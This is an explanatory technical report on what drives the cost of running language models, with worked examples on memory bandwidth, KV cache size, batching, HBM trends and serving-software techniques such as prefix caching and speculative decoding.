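# Which AI inference cost cuts can come from software alone and which must wait for new hardware

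## What it costs to run a model, and which parts can change quickly

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question, a piece of software or one step in a longer job. Training is the earlier computation in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A developer trains each version of a model once but runs it every time somebody uses it, so the bill for inference grows with use. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers now use more computation to run language models than to train them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and costs, estimates in its listing *Our latest work* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

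Inference gets cheaper when models, the software that serves them, or chips improve, or when chips become more plentiful. A software team can deploy some of these changes within days, but others have to wait until factories produce better chips or more of them.

### One request on one chip

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The same content takes up to 7.65 times as many tokens in Tamil as in English, according to *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a proposal for metering AI services. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed after training. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight.

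That arithmetic runs on accelerators ("chips" for short), processors specialized for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted beside the processor, holds the weights. HBM is the chip's most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

This example uses round numbers for an invented model and chip. The model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, so they fill 100 gigabytes of HBM. The chip can read 5 terabytes a second from that memory (its memory bandwidth) and carry out 2 quadrillion operations a second. A user sends a prompt of 5,000 tokens, and the model writes a reply of 10,000 tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning.

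The chip starts by reading the prompt, a phase called prefill. It processes all 5,000 tokens in parallel, so it can use each weight it fetches from memory for the whole prompt, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. At two operations per weight per token, 100 billion weights and 5,000 tokens require one quadrillion operations, which take the chip half a second.

Prefill also fills a store that the rest of the request depends on. In the step called attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, the chip computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. Later tokens need these again, so the chip keeps them in memory as the KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the cache's size, at two bytes per number, as:

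KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 counts the bytes per number. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, and its size is how many numbers are in each key or value list. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so it stores about 516,000 bytes per token. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a matching figure of 500 KB. The invented model stores only 100 KB per token, so its cache grows from 0.5 GB at the start of the answer to 1.5 GB at the end.

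The chip then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the last. In this phase, called decode, the chip rereads all the weights and the entire KV cache for every token. With the cache averaging 1 gigabyte, that means reading 101 gigabytes, which takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor is idle more than 99 percent of the time. The operator is therefore paying to move bytes out of HBM. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) makes the same point about decode in general.

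Operators get around this by serving many users at once. Serving software, which schedules requests and runs the model on chips, groups requests into a batch and processes them together. With 100 requests in the batch, the chip still reads the weights only once per step but produces 100 tokens. Each request has its own cache, however, so the chip must also read 100 gigabytes of cache per step, which lengthens the step from 20 milliseconds to 40. Each user gets 25 tokens a second instead of the 50 a lone user would get, but each token uses about a fiftieth of the chip time.

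The invented numbers are not far from real ones. *Token-as-a-Utility* reports that, at common context lengths, the cost of an output token varies by a factor of 10 to 48 depending on how full the batch is. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) compare choosing a batch size to choosing between a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, though the bus spreads that cost over dozens of passengers.

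### The cost identity

The cost of any piece of work that a model does is the product of three factors:

cost per task = tokens per task × chip-seconds per token × price per chip-second

A chip-second is one chip occupied for one second. Its price is what the operator pays to rent the chip, or to own, house and power it. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The invented chip costs $3.60 an hour, a figure chosen for convenience because it comes to a tenth of a cent per second.

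In the batch of 100, each output token uses 0.0004 chip-seconds, so the 10,000-token answer takes 4 chip-seconds and costs 0.4 cents. Prefill adds half a chip-second, or 0.05 cents, for a total of 0.45 cents. On a chip with no other users, the same task would cost about 20 cents. Because the three factors multiply, halving each would cut the cost to an eighth.

Chip-seconds per token rise as an answer gets longer, because every token adds to the cache that the next step must read. The identity leaves this out. For a request with a short prompt running alone, Feng and colleagues write the decode time of an answer of length L as cL + dL², where c covers reading the weights and a fixed overhead per step, and d covers reading the cache. They tested this on a small model from the Qwen family, with answers of up to a million tokens. On vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, the million-token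 answer took 1.80 times as long as a straight-line extrapolation from a 131,000-token answer would predict. The correction is negligible for ordinary chat but may matter for an AI that reasons at length about a research problem.

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists six causes of cheaper inference, most of which reduce chip-seconds per token. Quantization stores and computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to read. More efficient serving software wastes less of the chip's time. Longer training and better tuning let a small model match an older, larger one, so the chip has fewer weights to read.

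A new chip processes more tokens per second than an older one, but usually costs more per second. The H100 sold for $34,000, compared with $5,700 for Nvidia's 2016 flagship, but it performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures. Expanding the supply of chips affects only the price per chip-second.

Appenzeller's list leaves out the number of tokens used per task, which has since become an important part of the cost. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same benchmark, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). A model with a low cost per token can therefore still be expensive per task. Shortening those chains without losing accuracy saves money, as speeding up the chip does.

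### Cost and price

The remaining cause on Appenzeller's list is competition among companies that host open models. It narrows the gap between what inference costs the provider and what the customer pays, without changing any of the three factors.

A provider pays the same hourly rate for its chips however many tokens they produce. It breaks even when its output in tokens per second equals the server's cost per second divided by the price per token. If the owner of the invented chip charges $1 per million output tokens, it needs to sell 1,000 tokens a second to break even, which takes a batch of about 25 requests. With 100 requests it produces 2,500 tokens a second and earns 2.5 times the server's cost, but with only one request it loses money on every token.

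Flat prices per token follow cost only loosely. In *Token-as-a-Utility*'s calibrated model, they mispriced customers who shared a server by a factor of 7.36. Feng and colleagues also point out that revenue rises in proportion to the length of an answer while decode time rises faster, so a very long answer can become unprofitable before it is finished.

Margins also change for commercial reasons. When Erdil compared his cost estimates with market prices for two open Llama models, providers appeared to be charging less than twice what they paid to rent their GPUs. Sellers of something scarce can charge much more. The price premium on reasoning models fell from 83 times the price of ordinary models to 0.51 times within two quarters, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes the fall to the arrival of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model. R1 was also cheap to run, so the fall reflects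 both lower costs and thinner margins, and prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage will instead raise the price of access to the most capable models, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

List prices can also stay the same while costs fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that models already on sale barely changed in price. Nearly all of the decline came when new models entered the market. If a provider's engineers double the output of its servers, the provider may keep the saving, and Zhu's data, which exclude discounts, would not show it. A company that runs its own model for its own research pays the running cost rather than the list price, though it cannot sell the chip time it uses.

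### The same capability and the newest model

Claims that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive can both be true, because they often refer to different costs. One is the cost of a fixed capability, meaning the least it costs to reach a given level of performance, and the other is the cost of running the newest model, meaning whichever is best at the time.

The cost of getting the same performance from AI models has dropped steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

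Prices for the newest models have not fallen in this way. OpenAI's best model in late 2024, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, which Appenzeller notes was the same price as GPT-3 at its launch in 2021, and o1 used many more tokens to answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high effort setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which gives that example, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Developers have spent more than the savings on building larger models and letting them reason for longer.

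### What research could change on existing chips

A new capability therefore tends to cost the most when it first appears. The first AI able to do research as well as a human scientist may cost so much per task that its developer can afford to run only a few copies.

Forecasts of how many AI agents can run depend on how many chip-seconds each agent uses. Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the chips being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If the first human-level AI researcher needs a hundred times as many chip-seconds as those agents, the same chips will run a hundredth as many of them.

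Waiting would probably bring the cost down, as it has for earlier capabilities, but part of the earlier decline came from new chips. It is unclear how much of the needed cut the AI's own research could achieve on existing chips. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. With that stock fixed, research can still reduce tokens per task and chip-seconds per token, but it can do little to increase the supply of chips, which strongly affects the price of a chip-second.

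The possible changes fall into four classes, by how long each takes to come into use:

- Serving software runs on chips that are already installed, and Chen and colleagues describe improved releases that can be just days apart.
- Retrained models also run on installed chips, but they need experiments and a training run first, which usually means weeks or months.
- New chip designs take a year or longer on paper, by the account in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, before a factory begins to make them.
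- New factories, for processors or for memory, take years to build and equip.

Some savings depend on both software and hardware. Quantization, for example, is a change to the software or the model, but a chip can run 4-bit arithmetic at full speed only if it has circuits for it.

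## How memory bandwidth limits the output of a given chip

An installed chip has a fixed memory bandwidth and a fixed peak rate of arithmetic. From these two numbers engineers can work out the shortest time in which the chip could do a piece of work, using a rule known as the roofline model:

time for a step ≥ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate)

The rule uses the larger of the memory time and the arithmetic time, not their sum, because a chip can fetch the next numbers from memory while it multiplies the previous ones. Real programs run slower than this estimate. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains about 75 percent of its rated bandwidth and 70 percent of its rated arithmetic speed.

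### The balance point of an H100

Which of the two times is larger depends on how many operations the chip does with each byte it fetches. This ratio is the work's arithmetic intensity, a measure that Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, credit to Samuel Williams:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes read from memory

A chip's balance point is the intensity at which reading and arithmetic take equally long. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3.35 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The second figure assumes sparsity, meaning that the weights contain zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip some multiplications. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2024). The balance point is therefore about 590 operations per byte read. With 16-bit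 numbers the arithmetic runs at half that speed, so the balance point is about 295.

Prefill is usually well above the balance point. It does two operations per token for each one-byte weight, so a 1,000-token prompt gives 2,000 operations per byte, and any prompt longer than about 295 tokens keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decode for a single user does only two operations per byte, which uses about a third of a percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes prefill as multiplying a matrix by a matrix and decode as multiplying a matrix by a vector.

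Batching raises the intensity of the weight reads, since a batch of b requests does 2b operations per one-byte weight. Erdil gives the batch size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × peak arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

For an H100, this comes to a batch of about 295 requests with either 8-bit or 16-bit weights, because halving the bytes also doubles the arithmetic rate. Adding requests barely lengthens a step until the batch reaches that size, after which more requests slow everyone down without lowering the cost per token. The formula ignores the KV cache, so it is reasonable only when contexts are short.

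### A worked example

Suppose a server with eight H100s runs a dense model, meaning that every token uses all 70 billion of its 8-bit weights. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, so its key-value cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per number. The server is decoding for 64 users, each with 8,192 tokens of context. Its chips share the work evenly and together can read 26.8 terabytes a second from memory.

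Each step, in which every user gets one token, involves the following work:

- The weights fill 70 GB, and reading them takes 2.6 milliseconds.
- Each user's cache fills 2.7 GB. All 64 caches come to 172 GB, and reading them takes 6.4 milliseconds.
- Multiplying by the weights takes 9 trillion operations, or 0.57 milliseconds at the peak 8-bit rate. Attention adds about 0.17 milliseconds at the 16-bit rate, for a total of 0.74.

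The weights and caches come through the same memory connections, so their reading times add up to 9.0 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 10 percent of that time. At best, each user gets 111 tokens a second and the server produces about 7,100. At Erdil's figure of $2 an hour to rent an H100, a million output tokens cost $0.63.

The operator can change the batch size, with these results:

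| Requests in the batch | Reading weights | Reading caches | Whole step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 ms | 0.1 ms | 2.7 ms | 369 | $12.05 |
| 16 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 237 | $1.17 |
| 64 | 2.6 ms | 6.4 ms | 9.0 ms | 111 | $0.63 |
| 200 | 2.6 ms | 20.0 ms | 22.6 ms | 44 | $0.50 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 16 cuts the cost by a factor of ten, because 16 users share one reading of the weights. Increasing it from 64 to 200 saves only a fifth and makes each user wait two and a half times as long. The cache reads per token do not shrink as the batch grows, so the cost cannot fall below about $0.45.

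The floor exists because attention does few operations for each byte it reads. Many models let several attention heads share the same keys and values, and Erdil shows that with g heads per group, the chip does at most 2g operations for each number it reads from the cache. If the example's model has groups of eight and two-byte numbers, the limit is 8 operations per byte at any batch size, compared with a 16-bit balance point of 295.

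Reading the cache becomes expensive when contexts are long. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 KB of cache per token. Erdil calculates that at 100,000 tokens of context, each new token requires reading 36 GB of cache, and any batch of more than seven sequences requires reading more cache than weights. On rented H100s, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

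According to Erdil's analysis, models with ordinary attention and groups of 4 to 12 heads are always limited by memory bandwidth at long context. This follows from how developers designed those models. But DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache heavily, which requires extra arithmetic, so arithmetic can become its limit at contexts as short as ten thousand tokens.

Reading the prompt takes much less chip time per token than writing the output. For one of the 8,192-token contexts above, prefill takes about 1.1 quadrillion operations. The eight chips need 72 milliseconds for those operations and only 2.6 milliseconds to read the weights. Per token, prefill takes about a sixteenth of the chip time that decode takes in the batch of 64. Erdil estimates a smaller gap for short contexts, with a chip using three to five times as much of its arithmetic capacity in prefill as in decode.

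Nvidia has designed hardware around this difference. Rubin CPX, a chip it announced for prefill, uses memory with 2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about a tenth of what Nvidia then planned for the main Rubin chip. This memory costs less than half as much per gigabyte, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*.

### Memory capacity

Memory also has to hold everything the chips read. The eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves 570 GB after the weights are loaded, enough for 212 of the example's caches. The batch in the last row of the table is therefore close to the largest that fits.

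How much this matters depends on the speed users want. Erdil notes that an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of its 80 GB once. If users expect more than about 41 tokens a second, the chip cannot read a full memory in the time available for each token, so extra capacity would go unused. Elmeleegy (2026), writing for Nvidia, makes the same argument in *More Performance From Every Byte*. Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it raised HBM capacity per GPU by only about 3 percent from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, but Erdil's calculation supports the argument.

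The calculation assumes that the chip reads everything it stores at every step. Mixture-of-experts models break that assumption when batches are small, because each token uses only a small part of the weights but memory must hold all of them. Llama 4 Maverick fills 746 GB, against 288 GB on a high-end GPU, according to *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026), so it needs several chips to run. Capacity can also be a tighter limit than bandwidth for slow, cheap work such as overnight jobs, where the operator wants a very large batch. *FlashAccel* (2026) argues that too little HBM keeps batches small during decode and leaves arithmetic units idle.

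### Links between chips

When several chips share a model, each computes part of every layer. The chips must then add up their partial results and send the total to every chip, an exchange known as an all-reduce. An H100's links to other chips in the same server, called NVLink, carry 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, less than a seventh of its memory bandwidth. Erdil assumes 50 gigabytes a second per chip between servers.

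In decode, the delay before data starts to flow usually matters more than these rates because the messages are small and frequent, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Erdil puts the startup delay of an all-reduce at about 6.8 microseconds and counts up to four per layer. At four per layer, a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for every token, which take at least 2.2 milliseconds in startup delay alone. Reading all the weights in the worked example took 2.6 milliseconds. Small groups of chips can use fewer exchanges, but they cannot avoid the delay entirely.

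### Speed and cost

These delays limit how much speed a provider can gain by adding chips. In Erdil's model, spreading the weights over more chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, so past a certain number of chips, each token takes longer. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the model gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second, on 24 H100s. The 369 tokens a second in the first row of the table accounts only for bandwidth, so a real server would not reach it.

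For the same reason, faster memory speeds up a single user's output less than proportionally. Erdil finds that at short context, doubling the bandwidth shortens the wait for each token by about 20 percent or less. Groq's chips hold a small amount of memory on the processor itself and read it at up to 80 terabytes a second, more than twenty times the H100's rate. But in the 2024 market data Erdil used, Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best provider on Nvidia chips.

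Extra memory bandwidth is more useful to someone who wants as many tokens as possible from a fixed set of chips, and can tolerate slow generation, than to someone who needs tokens quickly. With 64 long requests in the worked example, doubling the bandwidth would save 4.5 milliseconds per step without lengthening the exchanges.

Providers choose a setup somewhere between the cheapest and the fastest. Erdil could match the market data only by assuming that customers value a token in proportion to roughly the cube of the speed at which tokens are generated. On that assumption, the best setup for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and short contexts uses eight H100s and a batch of 127, and produces 69 tokens a second for each user at $0.52 per million tokens. The best setup for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 uses 31 H100s and produces 35 tokens a second at $6.54 per million. The larger model has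 about six times as many weights but costs more than twelve times as much per token, partly because the provider pays to keep it from becoming even slower.

### Arithmetic and bandwidth over time

The arithmetic speed of chips has grown faster than their bandwidth for decades. William Wulf and Sally McKee called this gap the "memory wall" in 1995. Gholami and colleagues fitted trends to server chips over 20 years and found that every two years, peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over the full 20 years, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 60,000, memory bandwidth by 100 and link bandwidth by 30.

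The newest chips follow this pattern less closely. Nvidia's Rubin, which went into full production in 2026, uses HBM4, the latest generation of HBM. The comparison below uses Nvidia's current published specifications for Rubin, without sparsity.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.99 quadrillion | 4 quadrillion | 4.0× |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1.98 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion | 8.8× |
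| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7× |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6× |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3× |

Bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic for 16-bit work, lowering the balance point from 295 operations per byte to 208, but for 8-bit work the balance point has risen from 590 to about 910. Nvidia has added most of the new arithmetic capacity in low-precision formats, which inference is moving toward, so in practice the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth is still widening.

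Eight Rubin chips could do the memory reads in the worked example in 1.6 milliseconds instead of 9.0, because their memory bandwidth is 5.7 times as high. Their 8-bit arithmetic speed increases by more than that, but the excess would go unused.

Memory capacity has grown more slowly than bandwidth and may fall in some products. During the memory shortage of 2026, Nvidia reportedly tested versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with as little as 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

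### Why bandwidth is hard to raise

HBM consists of DRAM dies, thin pieces of silicon holding ordinary computer memory, stacked on top of one another. Each stack connects to the processor through a fixed number of data pins, so its bandwidth is simple to work out:

bandwidth of a stack in bytes per second = pins × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

The first HBM, in 2013, had 1,024 pins running at 1 gigabit a second each, which gave each stack a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second. For ten years, nearly all the improvement came from faster pins, which reached 9.8 gigabits a second in HBM3E, according to Ma and Patterson's figures. The HBM4 standard doubled the pins to 2,048 but set their speed at 8 gigabits a second, which gives about 2 terabytes a second per stack. Bandwidth per stack therefore grew sixteenfold in 13 years, or about 1.5 times every two years, close to the older trend that Gholami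 and colleagues measured.

Nvidia's Rubin chip shows how hard it is to raise memory bandwidth. Nvidia first advertised 13 terabytes a second. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia then tried to catch up with a rival AMD chip by asking memory makers for pins that run well above the standard speed, and that the makers were struggling to deliver them. At the January 2026 launch, Nvidia promised 22 terabytes a second from eight memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. To reach that, each pin must carry about 10.7 gigabits a second.

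In October, Nvidia lowered its memory bandwidth targets for Vera Rubin, according to Amir (2026) in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The new figure is 19.2 terabytes a second, or about 9.4 gigabits per pin. The chip's rated arithmetic speed did not change, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

Adding more stacks also raises bandwidth, but they have to sit along the edges of the processor. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a typical layout with two stacks on each long edge of a die, and eight stacks in a package of two dies. Doubling a die's length and width would give it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory. Nvidia's GPUs went from four stacks to eight between the V100 of 2017 and the Blackwell generation, and Rubin still has eight.

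Taller HBM stacks mainly add capacity, because the extra dies share the same pins. They are also harder to make. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The cost of standard DDR4 memory fell by about half on both measures from 2022 to 2025.

Energy also limits bandwidth. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 1.6 terabytes a second draws about 40 watts, or roughly 3 trillionths of a joule per bit. Moving 19.2 terabytes a second at that energy per bit would take about 470 watts, compared with a maximum of 700 watts for an entire H100.

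Engineers have designs that get around some of these limits, each with a drawback:

- Memory on the processor itself, as in Groq's chips, is very fast but takes up a lot of room. At about 230 MB per chip, the weights in the worked example would need more than 300 chips. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, which makes a much larger chip on the same principle, both had to add external memory later.
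- High-bandwidth flash would stack flash memory in the way HBM stacks DRAM, with about ten times the capacity and similar reading speed. It wears out with repeated writing, so it suits the fixed weights better than a constantly growing KV cache.
- Stacking memory directly on top of the processor would use the whole surface for connections instead of the edges, and would shorten the distance each bit travels. Such a stack is harder to cool.

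All of these need new hardware, and none would raise the bandwidth of a chip that is already in a data center.

### What software can change

Software can reduce the bytes a chip moves for each token, but it cannot raise the bytes per second above what the hardware allows. It can only use more of the available bandwidth. If a program sustains 75 percent of the rated bandwidth, as Erdil assumes, using all of it would increase output by at most a third.

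Reducing the number of bytes the chips read can raise output much more. In the worked example, storing the weights in 4 bits and the caches in 8 would halve the bytes read. A step would take 4.5 milliseconds instead of 9.0, and the same eight H100s would produce twice as many tokens. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but it can fetch 4-bit weights and convert them before it multiplies.

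In the example, memory reads take 9.0 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 0.74, so engineers could cut the bytes read by a factor of about twelve before arithmetic became the bottleneck. To lower the cost per token further on the same chips, they would also have to reduce the number of operations.

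## Getting more output from installed chips with better serving software

The 9.0-millisecond step in the worked example is a best case for a full batch of 64 users. Real servers often run with half-empty batches, process the same prompt repeatedly and leave some chips idle until others finish. Engineers can recover much of this lost time by improving the serving software, without changing the model or the chip.

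The time a server loses depends on its traffic, and a growing share of traffic comes from AI agents, which call a model many times per task. SemiAnalysis measures this workload with AgentX, a benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. AgentX is part of InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, which Chen and colleagues launched in 2025.

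### Continuous batching

The simplest server runs a batch of requests until the last answer is finished, then starts the next batch. This wastes capacity because answers differ greatly in length. When AgentX ran on DeepSeek V4, an open Chinese model, the median answer had 413 tokens but one in a hundred had more than 8,600, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. A fixed batch of 100 such requests would typically run for about 8,600 steps, and half of its slots would be empty for 95 percent of that time.

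With continuous batching, the scheduler fills the empty places by replacing finished requests with waiting ones after every step. SemiAnalysis' figures suggest an average answer of roughly 1,000 tokens, so the fixed batch would use only about an eighth of its places. The saving in chip time is less than eightfold because steps are shorter when a partly empty batch has fewer caches to read. vLLM and its main open-source rival, SGLang, both use continuous batching, so the gains reported below come on top of it.

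Long prompts can still hold up short requests queued behind them. vLLM normally processes prompts in chunks, in order of arrival, so one long prompt can take up every chunk for many steps. Limiting each request to 512 prompt tokens per step raised the throughput of DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 chips by up to 93 percent over the default, according to vLLM (2026), but this limit makes long requests wait longer for their first token.

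### Paged KV cache

A batch can grow only until its caches fill the memory. A server that reserves one contiguous block of memory for each request must make it large enough for the longest text the request might reach. Suppose the model in the worked example accepts up to 131,072 tokens. The server would reserve 43 GB per user, so the 570 GB left after loading the weights would hold only 13 users. If it reserved space for only the 8,192 tokens each user actually uses, it could hold 212.

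Paging removes this waste by dividing the memory into small blocks. A request gets a new block only when it has filled its last one, and a table records where each block is, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. By the earlier bandwidth calculation, going from 13 users to 212 would multiply the server's output by about 2.7.

vLLM has used paging since its early versions, under the name PagedAttention, so recent gains come from refinements. Its first layout for DeepSeek V4 split the cache into 92 separate arrays and lost space to padding. A packed layout saved roughly 10 percent of cache memory.

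### Prefix caching

An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, and the median AgentX session has 43 turns. Without caching, the chips would prefill the same text dozens of times. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache from earlier turns, so the chips process only the new text.

According to vLLM's figures, more than 96 percent of the input in AgentX sessions is text that the server has already processed. With prefix caching, the chips therefore prefill less than 4 percent of the tokens they otherwise would. Prefill time falls by somewhat less, because new tokens still have to attend to the whole conversation. Prefix caching doesn't reduce the work of decoding, since the chips still read the full cache for every output token.

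DeepSeek passes much of this saving on to customers. Its V4.1-Flash model, released in September 2026, costs $0.15 per million new input tokens outside peak hours but $0.003 per million cached ones, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026).

The stored caches soon outgrow the HBM, so operators move them to ordinary memory and disks. DeepSeek's store holds about 100 pebibytes, or 113 million gigabytes, according to *DeepInfer* (2026). The server also has to send each turn of a conversation to a machine that can reach the right cache. Cache reuse falls sharply if the turns go to different machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

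### Speculative decoding

Decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle, and speculative decoding uses them. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass, as it would process a short prompt. The main model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. With the standard rule for accepting tokens, the output has the same statistical distribution as if the main model had generated it alone.

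Suppose the draft has k tokens and the main model accepts each one with probability a, independently of the others. Every pass yields one token for certain, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

Drafting also takes time. If each draft token takes a fraction c of a normal step, and checking the draft takes no longer than a normal step, then:

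speed-up = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ [(1 − a) × (1 + kc)]

With a = 0.7, k = 3 and c = 0.05, each pass yields 2.53 tokens and takes 1.15 times as long, so generation is 2.2 times as fast. In the worked example, that would cut the cost of a million output tokens from $0.63 to $0.29. Drafting ten tokens instead of three is no faster, because the main model rarely accepts the later ones.

Checking adds almost no time in that example. Processing four tokens per user instead of one raises the arithmetic time from 0.74 to about 3.0 milliseconds, still well below the 9.0 that memory reads take. In very large batches with short contexts, arithmetic is already the bottleneck, so the extra work slows generation for all users. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found smaller gains at large batch sizes for this reason. They also note that in mixture-of-experts models, the extra tokens may need different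 experts, so the chips have to read more weights.

Some models have built-in drafting, called multi-token prediction, which developers train along with the rest of the model. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, turning it on cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a 4.4-fold reduction and a larger saving than in the example. Speculation can save more when an operator must give each user a fixed speed, because faster decoding also leaves room for a larger batch.

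The gains from refining a mature system are much smaller. DeepSeek's serving software, DeepInfer, drafts five tokens at a time, predicts which ones the main model will accept and checks only the most likely. This cuts the number of draft tokens checked by about 30 percent, and DeepSeek estimates that it raises throughput by 4 to 7 percent at its production load, according to *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026).

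### Separating prefill from decode

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Disaggregated serving gives each phase its own group of chips, and the prefill group sends each finished KV cache to the decode group.

Engineers can then configure each group of chips for its own work. In vLLM's test with a 32,000-token prompt to DeepSeek V4, prefill ran 2.65 times as fast when eight chips divided the prompt among them as when they divided each layer's calculations. Dividing the prompt requires each chip to hold a full copy of the cache, which would waste memory in decode, so the method works best on chips reserved for prefill.

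On Nvidia hardware, Patel and colleagues found that separate groups produced more tokens per chip than shared groups at almost every speed per user. On AMD's MI355X, separation helped only with large batches and slow output, probably because AMD's kernels were poorly optimized. The InferenceX site's published figures make separated setups look 1.4 to 2.5 times as productive as they are because the site divides output by the number of decode chips alone, according to doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026).

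Separating prefill from decode also requires enough traffic to keep both groups of chips busy. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 chips for prefill and 64 for decode.

### Spreading experts over many chips

An operator with many chips can divide them into small groups, each running its own copy of the model. This is simple, but every group has to read its own copy of the weights.

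DeepSeek-R1 has about 670 billion weights, most of them in its experts. If 32 chips share one copy of the model, each chip holds about 21 billion weights, by Patel and colleagues' figures. If the same chips are split into four groups of eight, with one copy per group, each chip holds about 84 billion. With large batches, nearly every expert is in use at every step, so sharing one copy across all 32 chips cuts the number of weights each chip reads to about a quarter. Engineers call this wide expert parallelism.

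Spreading experts over more chips requires more communication, because the chips send tokens to one another at every expert layer and wait for the slowest. With small batches, some experts get many tokens and others none, so part of the hardware sits idle. In vLLM's tests of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, spreading experts over 16 chips beat an eight-chip alternative only once each chip had more than three requests. Larger groups also need fast links, so the method helps more on racks that connect dozens of chips than on older eight-chip servers.

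### Kernel tuning

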